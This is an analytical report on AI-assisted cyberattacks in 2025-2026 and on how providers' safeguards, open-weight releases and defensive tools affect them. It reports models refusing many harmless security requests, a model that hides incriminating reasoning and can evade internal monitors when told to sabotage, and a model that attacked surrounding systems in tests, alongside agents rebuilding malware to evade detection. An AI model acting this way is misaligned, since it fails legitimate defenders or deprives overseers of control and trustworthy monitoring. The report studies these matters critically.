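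A modest rise in the average score could cause such a change. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, raising the average by about 6 points increases the share of scores above a fixed threshold from 33.5% to 56.1%.

Users' requests also changed only a little. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves of the year. Searches for other accounts on a network increased by 8.9% and automated exfiltration by 6.2%, while the development of malware and other tools fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. Attackers search for accounts and exfiltrate data after breaking in, so these changes support the researchers' view that more users were working inside victims' networks.

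Better detection could produce the same pattern. If Anthropic's investigators became better at recognising attackers at work inside a network, they would ban more of them and describe their activity more fully. The share of riskier accounts would then rise even if attackers behaved as before. Guru and colleagues accept that improved detection may have contributed, but do not estimate by how much. They could test this by applying the later detection methods to the records from the first six months.

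The researchers also conclude that more attackers are using AI. That may well be true, but they cannot infer it from a sample of banned accounts chosen for their detailed records.

### GTG-20006: espionage against Ukraine and its supporters

Anthropic's September report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, GTG-20006, apparently worked for the Russian state. Anthropic found that the group's methods and targets were consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies, think tanks and defence companies, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe.

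The group used AI to extract and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The group took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on more than half a million companies from a government technology authority in North Africa. It copied mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone components. It also stole the development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built and who supplied its parts. It compromised at least three hotel guest Wi-Fi providers to reach people connected with Ukraine.

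The group used Claude at every stage. Claude helped research targets and build the phishing sites, and under the group's direction it ran commands on victims' systems, collected passwords and moved through networks. Scheduled jobs renewed stolen access and copied files from victims' cloud storage without human involvement. A person still chose each target, and otherwise intervened mainly to improve the agents' instructions.

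The group also had agents check whether security products recognised its malware. If one did, the agents changed and rebuilt the program until it was no longer detected. In the past, a new detection rule slowed an espionage group down because a programmer had to rewrite the tool. Anthropic argues that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get past new rules faster than defenders can write them. It does not say how long a rebuild took or how long the new version stayed hidden, so we don't know how large this advantage is.

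Microsoft had described the method of the hotel attacks in July 2026, which supports part of the account. But the evidence for how much of the work the model did again comes only from Anthropic's records.

### GTG-50014: theft and extortion

Anthropic uses the name GTG-50014 for several criminals it suspects of being affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing large amounts of data and demanding payment not to publish it. The suspected affiliates had separate tools but similar methods and aims.

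Most of their break-ins started with passwords or access keys that someone had exposed. One French-speaking operator had software download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for keys that programmers had left inside. The affiliates then looked for customer data, and where the victim supplied software to other companies, they went on to those companies' data too. The victims included:

- a technology provider, from which they took over a terabyte, including millions of payment card records and hundreds of thousands of national identifiers
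- an airline, where the criminals reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records
- an online software company, through which they took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

The affiliate who had robbed the software company also copied more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, which let software into an account without a password. Copying the tokens from more than 40 organisations took about 34 hours. According to Anthropic, AI agents did nearly all of the work. In another case, criminals went from first entry to bulk theft within hours. In a third, attackers used one stolen token to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

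The operators often gave the model only a general goal, such as using a password to see what data they could retrieve. The model then examined the network, wrote and ran programs, summarised the results and tried again until it had finished. Anthropic says the operators may very often not have understood the networks they were stealing from. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and handled the extortion.

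The criminals also stole victims' keys for AI services and used them for further attacks, in one case for about three weeks. The victim pays for the computing, and the activity appears to come from a legitimate customer, so it is harder for a provider to count attackers by looking at accounts.

Anthropic warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, because people directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

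### Evidence from outside Anthropic

The AI chapter in Verizon's report relies on Anthropic's data, so it does not independently confirm the account study. But Verizon also has its own collection of more than 22,000 breaches, from sources such as police forces, insurers and forensic firms.

Phishing made up 44% of the techniques for getting in that Anthropic's banned users sought help with. Yet the share of breaches in Verizon's data that began with phishing has barely changed in the past few years. Verizon suggests that AI may help weaker groups write better messages without making those messages more likely to work. The steady share is a useful check on the click rates from phishing trials, but it is not conclusive, because the number of phishing breaches could still have grown. If phishing breaches doubled from 200 to 400 while all breaches doubled from 1,000 to 2,000, phishing's share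 would still be 20%.

Attackers exploited software flaws in 32% of the breaches in Verizon's report, up from 18% in the previous one. Such exploits also made up 32% of the entry techniques in Anthropic's data. The increase can't be attributed to AI on this evidence, because Verizon's incidents date from November 2024 to October 2025, and for much of that time attackers were still mostly pasting text from chatbots. The incidents also predate the models of 2026, so the report doesn't cover how attackers used them.

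Verizon also tested whether AI was leading attackers to unusual techniques. For each technique in Anthropic's data, it counted the known malicious programs or hacking tools that used it. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the techniques had one example or none. Most users had therefore asked for help with something others had already automated. The test could not have detected an entirely new technique, because Anthropic had sorted everything into MITRE's existing categories.

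IBM's estimate of AI use is much higher. It found that attackers had used AI in one in four breaches, 56% more than a year earlier, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). IBM examined 602 breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, according to the law firm Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). The estimate includes faked voices and video, so it doesn't measure the use of language models alone. It also depends on victims knowing how the attackers worked. Brackwell, for example, could more easily tell that a video call from its director was faked than that a model had written a phishing message.

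#### Three attackers' servers in Japan

The security company TrendAI examined three servers that attackers had left exposed, with their tools, target lists and logs. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes how differently the three operations used AI:

| Operation | Use of AI | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | 44 agents divided up the whole attack | Checked at least 19 organisations for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan |
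| August–September 2026 | A person led, and a model helped with planning and tools | Stole land and business records, passwords and email |
| January–October 2026 | An experienced operator used AI only to write tools and scripts | At least six campaigns against network equipment and servers |

The most automated operation produced a uniform report on every target, but the clearest case of theft came from the operation led by a person. The victim of that theft had left a server running with its default password. TrendAI wrote that AI had enlarged the attackers' workforce, "but the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors". Three servers are too few to show which approach is most common.

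#### One hacker and 1,200 websites

Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) reports that a security researcher watched a Chinese-speaking hacker break into the websites of more than 100 companies. Forlini's *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (2026) adds that the hacker's agents had tried more than 1,200 sites since 25 September. The victims included the farm equipment maker Deere and the engine maker Cummins. The hacker used models from DeepSeek and Anthropic, at a cost of about $5,000.

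That is about $4 per attempt and $50 per successful break-in, not counting the hacker's time or the work of setting up the agents. About one attempt in 12 succeeded. Those are poor odds for a spy who needs to get into one particular ministry, but a thief who will rob any online shop can make up for them with more attempts. This matches the earlier calculation, in which the number of thefts rose tenfold without the model improving any stage.

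Reuters could not determine whether the hacker had stolen any data, according to EconoTimes' *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (2026).

### A count of 289 incidents

The website *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists cyberattacks since 2023 in which attackers used AI or probably did. On 17 November 2026 it had 289 entries:

| Year | Incidents | AI carried out part of the attack itself |
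|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

The list comes from Daniel Miessler, who writes a newsletter on security and AI, not from a government or research institute. Miessler (2026) says in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* that the list is based on published reports and has certainly missed some cases and got others wrong. He built the site in autumn 2026, so the entries for earlier years depend on which old reports were still easy to find.

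The site rates the evidence for AI use as confirmed in 146 incidents, strong in 110 and suspected in 33. A "confirmed" rating can rest on a model provider's statement, as with GTG-1002, so it does not imply that anyone else has checked. Only 57 incidents were reported by two or more independent publishers, while 201 were reported by one and 31 are known only through another incident database.

The early figures provide little evidence about language models. All five incidents from 2023 involved faked voices or faces, including a fake kidnapping. In 2024, ten of the 27 incidents did, and another five, almost a fifth of the year's total, came from a single announcement in which Microsoft and OpenAI named five state-linked groups.

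Each entry is one operation, whatever its size, so a hacker who breaks into 100 companies counts the same as a caller who tries to deceive one employee with a faked voice. The total therefore doesn't measure the number of victims or the damage.

Publicity may explain part of the increase. After GTG-1002, investigators had more reason to look for signs of AI, journalists had more reason to report them, and model providers published more cases. The list must also miss many attacks. It has 80 incidents worldwide for 2025, whereas IBM's figures imply about 150 breaches involving AI among just 602. IBM may have used a looser definition, but the gap is too large for that to be the only reason.

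The share of incidents in which AI carried out part of the attack itself rose from zero in 2024 to 16% in 2025 and 45% in 2026. This share is better evidence than the total number of incidents, because a general increase in reporting would raise the total without changing the share. Reporters may still prefer stories about autonomous attacks, but the trend is consistent with what investigators have found on attackers' servers and with the "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks that Britain's NCSC reported in November.

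### Do sophisticated attacks still need sophisticated attackers?

The main conclusion of Anthropic's September report, stated in a heading, is that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". This could mean that one capable person can now do the work of a team, or that someone with little skill can do the work of an expert.

There is good evidence that one person can do a team's work. Besides the hacker with 1,200 targets, Anthropic describes a lone French-speaking activist who attacked 42 organisations, including European political parties and media, and broke into at least 14. The activist took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases, including party donors' details and about 140,000 records covering people's political opinions, and also built a search engine for finding people linked to a political movement.

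The evidence that unskilled people can do an expert's work is weaker. GTG-20006 seems to belong to a state service that had skilled staff long before it used Claude. ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) describes two Chinese undergraduates whose group found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. But they were hardly beginners, since both were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company and was applying for an offensive operations job at another.

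The ransomware seller of 2025, who apparently could not have written the encryption without Claude, is a better example. The French-speaking affiliate of ShinyHunters may be another, having left a server address and several passwords exposed while running a large theft operation, although this may show carelessness rather than a lack of technical skill.

#### What the account study adds

Guru and colleagues found only a weak correlation of 0.28 between a user's technical skill and the rest of their risk score. Differences in skill therefore account for about 8% (0.28 squared) of the variation in the rest of the score. They concluded that skill is a poor guide to how much a model helps an attacker.

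That conclusion goes further than the data allows. The score measures how worrying a case is, so a weak link between skill and score does not show that unskilled attackers succeed as often as skilled ones. The skill grades are also uncertain, because Claude assigned them from each user's prompts and tools. It may have mistaken experts who type short instructions for novices, or novices with good agent software for experts. Such errors would weaken the correlation even if skill mattered a lot.

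#### Ready-made scaffolding

When Anthropic exposed GTG-1002 in 2025, the scaffolding had been the hardest part of the group's operation to build, and it was unclear whether weaker groups could get anything like it. By late 2026, they could download similar scaffolding. Miessler tracks 154 open-source packages that let models carry out attacks or authorised tests. Investigators have found 14 of them in real attacks by 26 groups, and have tied seven to confirmed breaches. Anthropic found that several operations in its September report ran on public packages or versions of them.

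This is the strongest support for the claim about unskilled attackers, because it removes a specific obstacle. But an attacker still has to install the software, pay for or steal access to a model, and recognise when the agent is wrong.

In the contest described in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), participants using a model to solve security puzzles ran into faulty reasoning, invented facts and code that did not work. They came to trust the model less, especially if they knew a lot about such puzzles. A beginner might take longer to notice the same mistakes. But *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports that an agent made it easier for a novice to get started on security puzzles and find a strategy.

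Criminal forums show little sign of beginners becoming experts. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of the cybercrime underground, cites an analysis of 160 forum discussions and reports similar findings of its own. Forum members mostly tried to use mainstream models or get around their safeguards, and had very little success with AI products made for crime. As in 2019, people with a working method may have kept quiet about it.

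#### Interests, and the missing comparison

Anthropic has reasons both to play down misuse and to emphasise it. Each case it reports is an admission that its product helped a criminal, but striking cases also advertise its models' capabilities and support its calls for regulation. In the September report, Anthropic also accuses seven Chinese competitors of copying Claude's outputs to train their own models. Verizon, IBM and TrendAI all sell security services, so they may benefit from alarm about AI as well. Evidence that others can examine, such as the contents of attackers' servers, therefore deserves extra weight, although these interests don't make the companies' figures false.

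It is hard to know what the same attackers would have achieved without a model. Anthropic says it assesses how much a model helps attackers by looking at speed, scale and depth. Its claim that the campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier is an expert judgement rather than a measurement. Thieves could already copy a database within hours of breaking in, and an ordinary script can search a million apps. The agents took 34 hours to copy 2,100 sets of tokens, but it is impossible to say how much time they saved without knowing how long a person with conventional tools would have needed.

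The trial by Yu and colleagues made such a comparison, but only with recruits on a laboratory network. Investigators could compare real thefts from similar companies, some with traces of an agent and some without, recording how many people took part, how long each theft took and how much data they stole. But if the most capable gangs adopted agents first, their thefts would probably have been larger anyway. Following the same gang before and after it adopted a model would reduce this problem, though its targets and their defences would have changed in the meantime. Neither Anthropic nor Verizon has published a comparison of either kind.

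## What providers' safeguards achieve

The attackers in Anthropic's reports got useful work out of Claude before the company banned them. Those reports can't show how many others gave up after a refusal, so they are poor evidence of how well safeguards work overall.

Suppose the Brackwell gang asks a commercial model to write an exploit. The model may refuse, as its developer has trained it to do. If it doesn't, a classifier may still block the exchange. Classifiers are separate programs that check requests, answers or the model's internal activity for signs of misuse. Investigators may later notice a pattern in the gang's activity and ban its account. The gang may also be unable to use the strongest models, if the provider has delayed their release or reserved them for defenders whose identity it has checked.

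### Refusals, monitoring and bans

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the clearest figures on trained refusals. In the company's tests, which try to get a model to give disallowed help with cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell by about four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%.

OpenAI chose the requests, and people who want to misuse Astra will think of others. The percentage also counts every request equally, although an exploit for an unknown flaw can do far more harm than a phishing email. It doesn't measure how often the model refuses honest users, since a model that refused everything would score 100%. But OpenAI presents the result as an improvement in the model itself, and its classifiers and investigators may stop some of what the model lets through.

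A simple calculation shows how refusals and bans work together. Let *r* be the share of harmful requests the model refuses, and *b* the chance that any one request leads to a ban. The average number of harmful answers an account gets before the ban is:

harmful answers = (1 − *r*) / *b*

If each request has a 5% chance of leading to a ban, an account gets on average 8.2 harmful answers before being banned at Sol's refusal rate and 1.7 at Astra's. If weaker monitoring reduces that chance to 1%, Astra's figure rises to 8.5, which cancels the gain from better refusals. Both ban rates are invented, and the formula assumes that requests are independent and that a banned user doesn't return with another account.

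When OpenAI considers an account risky, it has Astra refuse a wider range of requests and monitors more of the user's activity. This matters because GTG-1002 divided its intrusions into small tasks that each revealed little about the whole.

Safeguards also work only when they are switched on. The models that breached Hugging Face were running without the safeguards used on OpenAI's public products, which OpenAI believes, based on later tests, would have prevented the breach. With Astra, the company added monitors that check the reasoning and actions of models using tools, and stop activity that looks unauthorised. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and when researchers told it to carry out sabotage, it could sometimes get past the company's internal monitors.

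Results from one safeguard test may not carry over to another. OpenAI built a simulation based on the Hugging Face breach to test whether a model given a very hard task would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But Astra attacked outside targets more often than Sol in AISI's simulations. The two organisations gave the models different tasks, so both results can be right.

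### What refusals cost defenders

A provider could stop nearly all misuse by refusing every question about security, but its model would then be useless to Brackwell's technicians. Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, measured how well ten models separate safe requests from risky ones. They collected 430 tasks, each based on software with a known flaw, and made three separate requests from each:

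- an analysis, in which the model finds a flaw and explains it
- a demonstration that the flaw is real, for example by making the program crash
- an exploit that uses the flaw to take control or steal information.

Demonstrations are the difficult case. A technician may need one to convince a software maker that a flaw exists, but some demonstrations are almost finished attacks. Three security experts therefore scored each demonstration by how much work an attacker would still have to do:

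| Score | What a correct demonstration gives an attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Proof that the flaw can be reached, but no real control |
| 2 | A limited effect, too weak for an attack by itself |
| 3 | A powerful, reusable means of attack that still needs finishing |
| 4 | The attack itself, or something that needs only trivial changes |

In the main analysis, the researchers counted 587 requests as safe: all 430 analyses and the 157 demonstrations with a score of 1 or 2. They counted the other 273 demonstrations and all 430 exploits as risky.

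To check the scale, the researchers asked two models to write exploits with and without a working demonstration to start from. With demonstrations that scored 4, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded in 26 of 27 cases, up from 15 without them. With those that scored 3, it succeeded in 17 of 24, up from 14. The scale therefore reflects real differences in how much a demonstration helps, but experts find it hard to apply. Pairs of experts gave the same score only 52.5% of the time, and they disagreed about whether a demonstration was safe in more than one case in six. A classifier therefore can't be expected to separate safe demonstrations from unsafe ones perfectly.

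Five of the seven closed models refused all 703 risky requests, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. GPT-6 Astra refused the smallest share of safe requests among the five. It refused all 157 safe demonstrations but only five analyses, so in effect it would only explain flaws. Claude Opus 5.5 refused the largest share. It also refused every demonstration, and its total implies that it refused nearly half of the analyses. A Brackwell technician who asked it to look for a flaw in the company's own shop software would have had only a slightly better than even chance of getting help.

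The other two closed models were not good at telling risky requests from safe ones. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 4% of the safe demonstrations and 13% of the risky ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused more of the safe demonstrations (93%) than the risky ones (76%).

The three open-weight models refused almost none of the 1,290 requests. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused five, MiMo V2.6 Pro ten and GLM 5.3 none. The three models completed between 59% and 64% of the risky requests whose results the researchers could check.

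Providers' filters, rather than the models themselves, accounted for 99.5% of the closed models' refusals, either by stopping the request or by passing it to a weaker model. *CyberDualEval* therefore mainly tests filters, whereas OpenAI's 91.5% seems to reflect the model's own training. A provider can adjust a filter without retraining the model, so the *CyberDualEval* results could change quickly.

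Filters also have to act in time. Astra's refusals were immediate in all but two of 865 cases. Opus 4.8 processed an average of nearly 250,000 tokens before a filter stopped it. In 12 cases, Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra produced a working demonstration or exploit before the refusal.

The researchers ran each request only once, and their results apply to ordinary access, not the access a provider offers to vetted defenders. They also counted every exploit as risky, although penetration testers write them with their clients' permission. The true burden on professionals may therefore be higher than 28% to 62%.

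Safeguards obstructed Hugging Face's defence during the July breach, though the attacking models ran without them. According to Saebo and colleagues, leading commercial models refused to help with critical parts of the defence, so the company switched to open-weight models that it ran itself.

### Judging a request by its content

Refusing whole topics blocks defenders too, and asking users what they intend doesn't work because attackers can lie, as GTG-1002 did. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose ignoring the stated purpose and judging what the answer would contain. They consider how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise the requested work takes, how much the answer would help a defender, and how often legitimate users make such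 requests.

The harm from answering a request depends on how much the answer raises an attacker's chance of success and how bad the attack would be, while the benefit depends on how much each defender gains and how many defenders ask. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people ask a model to explain a flaw in common shop software. If 990 are defenders who each avoid $100 of expected damage, and 10 are criminals who each cause an extra $2,000, answering everybody prevents $99,000 of damage and causes $20,000. Now suppose 1,000 people ask for a finished exploit. If 900 are testers who each avoid $100 of expected damage, and 100 are criminals who each cause an extra $20,000, answering everybody prevents $90,000 of damage and causes $2 million. A provider could then be right to refuse even though nine in ten of the people asking are honest.

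These calculations depend on numbers that nobody knows well. Linder and colleagues found that even experienced professionals could disagree about how much expertise a task requires, and they think data should replace expert guesses about how often defenders make a request. They acknowledge that their method judges one request at a time, so a provider would still need to monitor each user's requests together.

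### Verified access

In the exploit example, the provider would do better to answer the 900 testers and refuse the 100 criminals, but it can do this only if it knows who they are. OpenAI runs a programme called Daybreak for this purpose, and its *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two levels of access. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around the model for approved defenders. Daybreak Red gives them a model trained to refuse less, because GPT-5.6 Sol turned down some legitimate requests even without the filters. In November OpenAI added a specialised model, described in *GPT‑6 Cyber*, which it trained to find and fix flaws while staying within the limits a researcher sets.

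Most customers get less cyber capability than vetted users do. The standard release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced security work, including demonstrating flaws. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* notes that Anthropic and Google also reserve their most capable cyber models for vetted users.

*CyberDualEval* suggests that removing the filters could make a large difference, since they caused all of GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals. But a defender has to apply before an attack begins. A bank with a security department will probably have done so, whereas Brackwell may not learn of the programme until its model refuses to examine the intruder's files. An account without filters is also more dangerous if misused. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates were already stealing victims' keys for AI services, and an unfiltered key would be worth more to them. The provider therefore still has to monitor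 the people it has approved.

### How far behind open-weight models are

A provider's safeguards lose most of their value once attackers can download an equally capable model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) measured how long this takes by matching leading open-weight models with closed models that had performed about as well and counting the months between their releases.

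On 70 short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI therefore estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI considered the range result weaker evidence because it had fewer ranges than short tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true gap may have been slightly smaller.

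The open-weight models were cheaper too. A full-length attempt at a range cost about $85 with either Claude model and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

Later that month, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. In 41 tasks on exploiting flaws in part of the Chrome browser, it never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome. The best models did so in an average of 20 tasks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

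Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October, and Moonshot published the weights in November. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models performed similarly on three new ranges. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos 5, which dates from June, about five months before Moonshot published the K3.1 Pro weights.

*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small corporate network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. These numbers are too small to show that either model is better. Each successful Kimi attack cost about $42, and Kimi refused none of the tasks. As on AISI's earlier ranges, nobody was defending the networks.

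Neither model could complete Zero Energy, which GPT-6 Astra, released by OpenAI in September 2026, had solved in every completed run. If the gap stays between 4 and 7 months, an open-weight model of similar ability should appear between January and April 2027. Martin quotes a compatible forecast from the NCSC, which expects open-weight models to have the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027. Neither forecast is certain. AISI warned in July that its measurement could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that closed models made in the spring, though Kimi K3.1 Pro has since done so.

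The risk can grow even if open-weight models stay as far behind closed models as they are now, because the abilities that anyone can download keep improving. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of task that open-weight models can manage would grow almost sixfold in a year.

Restricting a closed model keeps attackers from using it while the gap lasts. The gap itself exists because strong models are hard to build, but restriction might lengthen it if competitors learn by copying a model's answers, as Anthropic accuses seven Chinese companies of doing.

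### Removing attack material from training

Developers of open-weight models cannot rely on filters or bans. They can train a model to refuse, but AISI notes that people who have the weights can often undo this training easily. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less skill to misuse.

Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed material related to cyberattacks so that the model would not extend what freely available models can do, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The company then compared several models on its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

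| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3. Without the removal, the new training would have raised the share of tasks solved by 57 percentage points. The removal reduced that gain by less than 10 points. Most of the improvement probably came from general training in programming and long tasks, which Moonshot could not remove without making the model worse at its ordinary work.

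Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more training, so leaving material out of the new training would not have removed knowledge already in Kimi K3. Filtering the data from the beginning might achieve more.

Moonshot kept its model below DeepSeek's on this test, so by this measure the release did not raise the level of skill available to everyone. But a criminal could choose DeepSeek's model instead, and AISI's December results show that even the filtered Kimi could match a restricted American model from June.

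### For and against restricting access

People who favour restriction argue that releasing weights is irreversible. OpenAI can tighten Astra's filters or withdraw the model at any time, but Moonshot cannot recall Kimi K3.1 Pro. Attackers also seem to value the best closed models, since GTG-1002 used Claude even though Anthropic could watch the group and ban it. Denying attackers the strongest model for five months therefore hinders them somewhat, even if they can use a weaker one.

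Critics object that much of the burden of safeguards falls on defenders. The best evidence for this comes from *CyberDualEval*, in which closed models refused many harmless requests that open-weight models answered. Restrictions can also exclude people for reasons unrelated to their trustworthiness. Martin reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos. Under that order, a British hospital's security team could be refused access even if it passed every check.

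In July, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM, signed an open letter supporting open models and urging Congress not to restrict them prematurely, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models because it sells the chips that run them, just as closed developers have a commercial interest in limiting free competitors. AISI, which sells neither chips nor models, says open-weight models benefit organisations by letting them keep their data private and adapt and study the models.

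One company's restriction may also achieve little if others do not follow. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, but OpenAI soon released GPT-5.5, which had similar cyber skills, to the public. OpenAI's safeguards still applied, so this was not the same as publishing the weights. In Musser's cost model, monitoring also adds little to a propagandist's costs if an open model performs 90% as well as the monitored one. In AISI's tests, the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro reached that level relative to Mythos 5, but not relative to Astra.

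The evidence supports restricting some kinds of help much more than others. Withholding Astra's ability to write exploits from unverified users denies attackers a capability they cannot yet download. Refusing to explain a flaw in Brackwell's own software protects almost nobody, because attackers can also get the explanation from open-weight models.

Restricting a model can delay others from reproducing it for about as long as in 2019, when two students reproduced the full GPT-2 six months after OpenAI announced and withheld it. But the reasons for wanting a delay are much stronger now. In 2019 OpenAI was worried about convincing generated text and had seen no serious misuse, whereas by 2026 investigators had documented thefts in which models did much of the work. Providers can also let people use a model without giving them the weights, so they no longer have to choose between publishing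 it and keeping it to themselves.

The time is also more useful now because software makers can use it to repair the flaws that Astra finds. EFF pointed out in 2019 that nobody could repair society's exposure to fake text. If software makers fix the flaws in the five months before an open-weight model can find them, and Brackwell installs the updates, the gang that downloads that model will have fewer ways into Brackwell's systems.

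## What defenders have gained from the same models

A head start of a few months helps defenders only if they use it to find flaws, fix them and get the fixes installed. Models have made finding flaws much faster, but fixing them still depends largely on people. A programme that reports thousands of flaws may therefore have fixed only a few hundred of them.

AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists three ways defenders can use AI: making systems harder to attack, detecting and investigating attacks, and automating the response. Most measurements so far concern the search for flaws.

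### DARPA's contest of 2025

DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that used language models and older analysis tools to find flaws in software and write patches without human help. *SoK* (2026), a paper analyzing the contest, calls the final in August 2025 the largest evaluation of its kind.

For the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs. The seven finalists together found 54 (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semi-final a year earlier, teams found 37% and patched 25%. DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws for the final and later corrected the number, so some older accounts give lower percentages.

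The teams took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch and spent about $152 per task. The totals include every flaw that at least one team found, so a company using only one of the systems should expect to find a smaller share of them.

The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and the teams supplied patches for 11. Nobody knows how many such flaws the 54 million lines of code contained, so the share they found can't be calculated. DARPA then offered the finalists prizes for finding and fixing flaws in important software. By March 2026 they had found 83, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

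### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to about 50 partners to search their own software, a programme it called Project Glasswing. After a month the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic did not say how many of these the partners had patched.

Anthropic itself searched more than 1,000 open-source projects and published separate counts for each stage. For flaws rated high or critical, they stood as follows on 22 May:

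| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Assessed by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the projects' maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Some maintainers had asked to receive reports before anyone had checked them, so the 530 flaws include some that only the model had assessed. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities and confirmed 97 patches, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

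The number of patches was low partly because software makers conventionally have 90 days to repair a flaw before its finder publishes it, and most of that time had not yet passed. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, were also overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic says a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that figure understates the wait if it leaves out flaws that had not yet been repaired.

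Companies fixed flaws faster in their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox 150 browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Companies using Claude Security, a tool that runs on a publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These companies could repair their software directly instead of reporting flaws to volunteers.

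#### The count after five months

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) checked Anthropic's public ledger nearly five months after the launch. By then, Anthropic had reported 26,153 findings, of which fewer than 10% had reached a maintainer. The ledger listed 202 as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches, which Garrity could not reconcile with the ledger's 202 fixes. By either count, developers had fixed less than 2% of the findings.

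Claude also overestimated how serious the flaws were. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers called only 51.3% high or critical. The headline totals of serious flaws may therefore be much too high, although even maintainers who know how people use a program can misjudge a flaw.

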